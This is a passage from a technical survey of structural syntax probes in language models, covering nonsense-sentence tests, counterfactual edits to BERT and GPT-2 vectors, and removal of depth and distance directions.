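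They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored Hewitt and Manning's distance probe by the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances, and the simple parser from Hall Maudslay's earlier comparison by UUAS, the share of correct edges.

All the models did worse on the invented words. The parser's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, but it stayed above every baseline. For BERT, it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with word positions.

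The distance probe kept less of its lead when words were replaced. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and, for each sentence length, uses a tree of the edges most common in the training data. BERT's lead shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour. For root identification, a similar baseline would choose the most common root position for each sentence length.

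Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, and that researchers shouldn't cite such probes as proof that models encode syntax. They don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the probes were trained only on ordinary words and could themselves be at fault. A fairer test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough invented words to do that.

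They add that undirected trees are an easy target. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, but over a billion possible trees when each link has a direction and one of UD's 36 labels. Undirected trees have no root, so the experiment does not measure root identification or depth.

Besides lacking meaning, invented words probably never appeared in the model's training data, so the model could not have learned how they behave in sentences. A person can tell from the ending of "briticists" that it is probably a plural noun, but a model that splits it into unfamiliar pieces may produce a vector unlike those of the nouns used to train the probe. Later studies therefore built nonsense from real words.

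### Nonsense made from real words

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) also trained their probes on nonsense sentences, which they made by replacing a third or two thirds of the words in Penn Treebank sentences. Each substitute had to occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. The probes' main task was to identify the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words, such as a noun phrase or a whole sentence. For RoBERTa, a linear classifier was right 84.4% of the time on ordinary text and 73.7% of the time when two thirds of the words were replaced in both training and testing.

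The pretrained model's lead over a BERT model with random weights fell only slightly, from 26.5 to 25.2 points. This suggests that most of what pretraining contributes to this task doesn't depend on sensible combinations of words. A classifier trained on the heavily altered text also scored 78.6% on ordinary sentences, so it had learned something that applies to both.

Part of the loss may again come from damaged grammar, because Arps and colleagues replaced function words too. One of their altered sentences begins "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills", with "growth without" replacing "chairman of". They also found that classifiers trained on altered text gave the most weight to largely different vector entries than classifiers trained on the original text did. They suspect the classifiers trained on altered text rely more on syntax and less on meaning.

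*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* replaces content words throughout the sentence, keeps function words, and adds rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" when the next word requires it. The study trained Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probe on ordinary text and tested it on both ordinary and nonsense sentences. The table shows the share of words with the right head in ordinary sentences, and how many percentage points that share falls on nonsense sentences. mGPT is a multilingual decoder.

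| Language | Multilingual BERT | Fall | mGPT | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1% | 7.3 | 59.5% | 12.6 |
| German | 84.4% | 3.4 | 84.2% | 6.8 |
| English | 74.2% | 3.8 | 58.9% | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0% | 4.4 | 69.6% | 6.2 |
| Russian | 75.4% | 3.2 | 75.6% | 5.4 |

These losses are far smaller than those La Malfa and colleagues reported, even though the sentences contain more new words. The comparison is rough because the scores measure different things. Two differences in method should also make the losses smaller here. This probe applies the same two linear maps to every word, and each sentence has one randomly generated nonsense version, rather than the most damaging version found by a search.

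The classifier that picks the root also labels every other word's relation to its head. When words were replaced to make grammatical nonsense, its accuracy with multilingual BERT fell by 1.5 to 2.3 points in four languages and by 5.5 in Arabic. This is the closest these experiments come to a root score on such sentences. But the accuracy is calculated over all words, and only one word per sentence is the root, so it could hide a much larger fall at the root.

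Linguistically trained speakers helped refine the rules for making these nonsense sentences. In a small evaluation, annotators judged 78% of the English sentences grammatical, 73% of the German and 87% of the French. An older method that matched only parts of speech and word forms reached 36%, 10% and 0%. In a separate test, probes also did worse when the substitutes matched only in part of speech and the language's own rules, not in grammatical relations. So some of the apparent dependence on meaning in cruder experiments probably comes from ungrammatical sentences.

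Chervenak's *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* reports a less favourable result from testing Hewitt and Manning's distance probe on BERT. Chervenak generated ten nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing words with others of the same part of speech and the same much finer grammatical category, which specifies what a word combines with. Chervenak then chose the version whose words were least likely to occur together, such as "The freezer is being adjourned" for "The company is being acquired", and required a parser to assign it the same tree as the original.

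UUAS was 52.4% on 500 such sentences and 76.4% on the originals. Two people experienced in diagramming sentences compared 80 pairs and agreed that the structure was the same in 68. On those 68 pairs, UUAS fell from 78.2% to 56.6%, so bad grammar is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

The probe's accuracy fell more on links between two content words, such as a verb and its object, than on links between a content word and a function word. One would expect this if the probe used associations in meaning, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.041). Accuracy also fell on some purely grammatical links, including those between articles and nouns.

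Chervenak notes that this fall is larger than BERT's in the Jabberwocky test, where UUAS went from 78.9% to 67.1%, and attributes much of Hewitt and Manning's result to knowledge of meaning. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Jabberwocky figures come from the parser probe and a different treebank. Choosing the strangest of ten versions also makes the test harder than a random replacement would. Still, a loss of 24 points is much larger than the four-point loss in the English results for multilingual BERT. Running both probes on both sets of sentences would show whether the probe or the choice of words causes the gap.

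Replacing words might reduce a depth probe's accuracy less than a distance probe's. A depth probe only has to estimate how far each word is from the root, not match a verb with its particular object, and articles and main verbs have typical depths in any sentence. But a probe could rely on those typical depths to stay accurate without recovering the tree. Replacing "dog" with "river" still leaves a noun, so a probe that has learned only that finite verbs tend to be roots would do just as well. Root accuracy on nonsense sentences is therefore most informative when they contain several verbs.

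None of these experiments includes a current decoder. The nearest evidence comes from Diego-Simón and colleagues, who tested Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They found that ungrammatical verb forms interfered with structural probes, but the predictability of individual words did not seem to affect the probes. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* confirms that nonsense is harder to predict than ordinary text for both of its multilingual models. If the finding about predictability also holds for nonsense, low probability alone can't explain why probes do worse on it, and lost associations between words or damaged grammar are more likely causes.

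## Whether models use the depth that probes read

A model's vectors can contain depth without the model using it. If one entry of each word's vector equaled the word's depth, but all later layers gave that entry a weight of zero, a depth probe would score perfectly, yet erasing the entry would not change the model's predictions. Depth could also be a by-product of information the model does use. To choose between "sleeps" and "sleep" after "The cat that the dogs chase", a model has to link the verb to "cat", and vectors that reflect such links will tend to reflect depth as well.

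Researchers have two ways to test whether models use the depth that probes read. They compare many models to see whether those with better probe scores make fewer grammatical mistakes, or they alter the vectors inside one model and see whether its output changes. The first method can find only a correlation, so showing cause and effect requires the second. An alteration is evidence about behaviour only if its effect reaches the output. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* swapped a verb's hidden state and found that probe distances changed in later layers, but it leaves open whether the model's behaviour relies on those distances.

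### Probe scores and grammar across 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues made the largest comparison. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

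They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. One was Hewitt and Manning's distance probe, another was the orthogonal version of it, and the last chose a head for each word. They applied each model's best probes to the grammatical BLiMP sentences and fitted a straight line across the models:

```
BLiMP accuracy = a + b × probe score
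```

| Probe | Gain in BLiMP accuracy per 10 points of probe score | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.3 points | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal distance | 1.3 points | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.0 points | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of these links is statistically significant, and the probe scores explain at most about 5% of the variation between models. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This task requires good vectors but no information about sentence structure. One version of this control had the only significant link with BLiMP as a whole (p = 0.031), and the effect was tiny.

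Anaphor agreement, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself", was the only one of the 13 phenomena significantly linked to a syntax probe. The distance probe explained about 27% of its variation and the orthogonal probe 36%. But the control probe explained 30% of the variation in irregular word forms, so a single link of this size is weak evidence that syntax is responsible. The slopes for subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect tree structure to help, were slightly negative.

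Agarwal and colleagues then checked individual sentences in four difficult sets to see whether the distance probe recovered the one edge that should decide the pair, such as the edge between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the sets, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases. That is about what chance would produce, since a model and a probe that were each right 60% of the time independently would match in 52% of cases. However, a model that got every pair right would also match a half-accurate probe half the time, whatever the model relied on. In another test, only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models for which UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs the model got right.

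These results are good evidence that a probe score can't replace a grammar test, but weaker evidence that models don't use the structure that probes find. With 32 models, the published figures for the distance probe are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 3 points in BLiMP accuracy per 10 points of UUAS. More than half of the models belong to four families, so they are not 32 independent cases. Two models could also rely equally on the same structure but store it in different forms, only one of which a linear probe can read.

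The comparison also provides little evidence about depth, because all three syntax probes recover edges, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a depth probe or score the root separately.

### Editing the depths of an ambiguous sentence

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested depth directly by editing BERT's vectors. They used sentences with a missing word and two possible parses, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". If the missing word is "she", the dog scratched the vet. If it is "quickly", the vet ran. Under UD, the two parses give these depths:

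| Word | Depth with "she" | Depth with "quickly" |
|---|---|---|
| When | 2 | 2 |
| the | 3 | 3 |
| dog | 2 | 2 |
| scratched | 1 | 1 |
| the | 3 | 2 |
| vet | 2 | 1 |
| (missing word) | 1 | 1 |
| ran | 0 | 0 |

The experiment had four steps.

1. Run the sentence through BERT up to a chosen layer.
2. Take the depths or distances of one parse as the target for a trained probe.
3. Keep the probe fixed and adjust the vectors by gradient descent, so that the probe's output moves towards the target.
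4. Run the remaining layers on the adjusted vectors, and compare the probabilities of missing words that fit each parse.

Both parses are possible, so the edit shouldn't simply damage the sentence. If BERT uses the edited information, moving the vectors towards the "quickly" parse should make adverbs more likely, and moving them towards the "she" parse should make adverbs less likely.

Edits through distance probes had this effect on BERT-large, most clearly with a three-layer non-linear probe. When Tucker and colleagues edited any layer from 5 to 19, adverbs were significantly more likely after an edit towards the "quickly" parse than after one towards the "she" parse. They found a similar effect in sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where one parse requires "was" and the other "were". Edits through depth probes had little consistent effect, whether the probes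 were linear or non-linear. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, no probe worked consistently.

Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT uses something like tree distance to predict missing words. But the depth probe had a harder task, because the edited depths specify the new parse less fully than the edited distances do. In the example, switching parses changes 12 of the 28 distances between words but the depths of only two of the eight words, each by one level. A depth of 2 also doesn't determine which of the words at depth 1 is the parent of "vet".

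The experiment doesn't test root identification, because the root is "ran" in both parses of the example and "saw" in both parses of the other sentence. Testing it would require sentences whose two parses have different main verbs.

### Why an edit can miss the information

The failure with depth depended partly on the probe. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that BERT may store the same information more than once. Suppose a vector contains two copies of a word's depth, and the probe reads one while BERT's later layers read the other. Editing the vector through the probe changes only the copy the probe reads. BERT's prediction stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that BERT doesn't use depth.

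To look for such copies, they split BERT-base's vectors at layer 4 into halves of 384 entries and estimated how much information each contained about word depth. The estimates were 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for one half, 2.6 for the other and 2.7 for the whole vector. If the halves held separate information, the whole would contain about 4.8 nats, so most of the information in each half must also be in the other.

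The absolute values look too high, because 2.7 nats is enough to distinguish about 15 equally common depths, and word depths are much less evenly spread than that. Some of the duplicated information may also be word identity, since each half probably encodes which word it represents, and a word alone is a fair guide to its depth.

Their solution was to train probes with dropout. Dropout hides random entries of the vector, so the probe can't rely on any particular entry and has to use all the useful ones. An edit made through the probe then changes more of the copies of the information.

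Dropout largely reversed the result for depth. With standard depth probes, Tucker and colleagues again found that edits had little or no effect on BERT's predictions. With 40% dropout, the edits moved the predictions in the expected direction, although edits made with distance probes still had larger effects. Depth edits also worked on a BERT-base model fine-tuned to answer questions. The question-answering model that showed no consistent effect in 2021 was based on BERT-large. For "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", editing the vectors changed the probability that the answer began with "the men". The effects were smaller for other kinds of ambiguity, such as who has the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope".

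Dropout lowered the probes' root accuracy but made their edits more effective, so the depth probe that finds the most roots may not be the one that best captures the information BERT uses. A researcher who chooses a layer or probe by root accuracy alone could miss a real effect.

Two other versions of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, showed no effect with any probe. They answered "yes" to every test item before and after the edits, and the probabilities never moved by more than one percentage point in the tests with distance probes. These models may not be using syntax, but their uniform answers also make them poorly suited to this test.

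The successful edits show that BERT uses something the depth probe also responds to, but this may not be depth itself. Moving "vet" from depth 2 to depth 1 also makes it more like the subject of a main clause, and gradient descent can change any feature that helps the probe reach its target. An experiment that changed depth while keeping each word's grammatical role the same would test whether BERT uses depth itself.

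### Evidence from decoders

In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) had less success with depth in a decoder, GPT-2. They edited its vectors partway through sentences that start like "Even though the band left the party", before the model had processed the words that settle the parse. "The party" could still be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on".

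One of Eisape and colleagues' probes used Hewitt and Manning's measures to build the tree one link at a time. Predicted distance determined whether to link two words, and predicted depth determined which was the head. Edits through this probe did not change GPT-2's predictions in the expected way, even though the researchers used dropout, but edits through a small neural network that chose the links directly did. At layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, these edits made continuations that fit the new-clause parse about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20.) The researchers describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

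GPT-2 may therefore use information about the parse that isn't arranged as linear depths and distances. But the depth probes that worked on BERT were non-linear, while the GPT-2 probe was linear, so the different results may come from the probes rather than the models. Because a single probe combined depth and distance, the experiment can't show which of them failed.

Redundancy also complicates a more recent test of GPT-2. Timkey and Linzen (2026, *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*) studied four attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. They forced all four to attend to the wrong noun. For example, in "The flower by the bed is", the heads could attend only to "bed", which should make "made" a more likely next word than "blooming".

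Timkey and Linzen's measure is 1 when GPT-2's preference matches a sentence with only the true subject, and 0 when it matches a sentence with only the other noun. It fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated "flower" as the subject. The effect was significantly larger than that of the same change to four random heads on one measure, but not on another. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also exist elsewhere in the network. They tested 48 sentences of one type on the smallest GPT-2, so larger models may behave differently.

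Other edits to internal structure have had clearer effects. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), edits that followed sentence structure reliably changed how models made sentences passive or shifted their tense, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. The study didn't use a depth probe, but its results make it less likely that models do these tasks using word order alone.

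### Removing depth altogether

Instead of moving depth towards another value, researchers can remove it. If a unit vector w marks the direction along which a linear probe reads depth, they subtract that part of each hidden state h:

```
h′ = h − (w · h) w
```

After this, w · h′ is zero for every word, so the probe gives them all the same depth. The researchers then check whether the model does worse, and whether removing a random direction does as much harm.

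*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested whether small transformers trained on sequences of brackets use depth, which here is the number of brackets still open. A probe could read depth with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing a few distance directions also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions did substantial damage.

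Bracket matching illustrates why a model might not need depth. After "( [ {", a model can choose the next closing bracket from the most recent open one, without counting how many are open. Similarly, verb agreement depends on which noun is the subject, regardless of its depth. But real sentences are much more varied than bracket strings, and a small bracket model is only a rough guide to what a large language model needs.

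Where researchers remove the direction also matters. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) passes the altered vectors only through the final output step, without rerunning the layers in between. This tests whether the output step uses the direction, but not whether another layer uses it to compute something else.

### Trees of tasks and reasoning steps

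Dawes and colleagues combined depth probes with removal in much larger models, but their trees describe tasks and reasoning steps rather than sentences. In the main task, path-finding, the trees have a depth of 1 or 2 (three or seven nodes), and the model has to list the shortest path between two nodes or through three. The best of the six models, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, solved 88.5% of the 1,000 problems exactly.

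1. Collect the vectors for the node numbers in the model's final answer, at each layer.
2. Within the ten directions of greatest variation, fit the depth direction and train a distance probe that uses five dimensions.
3. Combine the two into a six-dimensional subspace, and remove it from every vector at layer 31 while the model answers again.
4. Measure how many previously correct answers the model now gets wrong, and compare this with several other removals.

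Removing the six depth and distance dimensions reduced accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which the model's vectors varied most over its whole written reasoning. It reduced accuracy somewhat less than removing the six directions in which the node vectors alone varied most. Removing the entire vector reduced accuracy to zero. The weakest control was removing six random directions.

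Dawes and colleagues see this as evidence that the subspace is causally important. The model clearly depends on something in it, but the comparison doesn't establish that this is the hierarchy. The subspace lies within the ten directions of greatest variation, and removing directions chosen only for their variation did at least as much harm. The experiment also removed depth and distance together, so it can't show what depth alone contributes.

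Two further results suggest that models may not use all the information that probes can easily read. Keeping 50 directions instead of ten made the probes considerably more accurate, but removing what they found then had much less effect on the model's output. Across the three reasoning models, the share of problems solved rose with model size from 23% to 89%, while the depth probe's best correlation stayed around 0.4 (0.39, 0.42 and 0.37). The distance probe's error fell by about two thirds over the same range. Performance on this task therefore seems to track the distance probe's accuracy more closely than the depth probe's, though three models are too few for a firm conclusion.

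For maths problems, Dawes and colleagues removed depth and distance separately. They took 400 written solutions from each of two 14-billion-parameter models and used another language model to label which earlier steps each step depended on. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on problems the models had originally solved.

| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
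|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

For the reasoning model, removing depth was no worse than removing random directions. The percentages correspond to 11 and 10 lost answers out of about 364. The chat model lost about three times as many answers when depth was removed as when random directions were removed. This is the study's best evidence that a model uses depth specifically. Dawes and colleagues attribute the chat model's larger losses to a more fragile computation, not to a better representation of the hierarchy.

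On two tasks from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning, removing the probes' directions changed many answers but lowered overall accuracy only from 21.2% to 20.0%. When asked to find the common ancestor of two nodes, the reasoning model kept 17 of its 33 correct answers after this removal, compared with 24 after removing random directions. But it also correctly answered 16 questions it had previously gotten wrong, so its accuracy on this task stayed at 40%.

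### Whether depth is harder to represent than distance

In the same experiments, the depth probe carried over to larger trees much less well than the distance probe. Dawes and colleagues attribute this to depth's need for a stable reference to the root. But the depth probe was already less accurate on new trees of the original size, where its correlation for the 14-billion-parameter model was only 0.37.

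On the two HiBench tasks, by contrast, depth was much easier to read than distance. The same was true of the reasoning model's maths solutions, where the best correlations were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. These results are consistent with the explanation about the root, because the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same kind of problem. A probe can learn where the root usually lies in one set of problems and fail on larger trees.

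Depth may also have been easier to predict in the maths solutions because a probe can succeed by reading a step's position when each step builds on the one before. In such solutions, depth and position are nearly the same. Consistent with this, depth was slightly easier to read in the chat model's solutions (0.52), which were shorter and more often linked each step to the previous one. Training both probes on short solutions and testing them on longer ones, with position as a baseline, would show whether depth still has an advantage.
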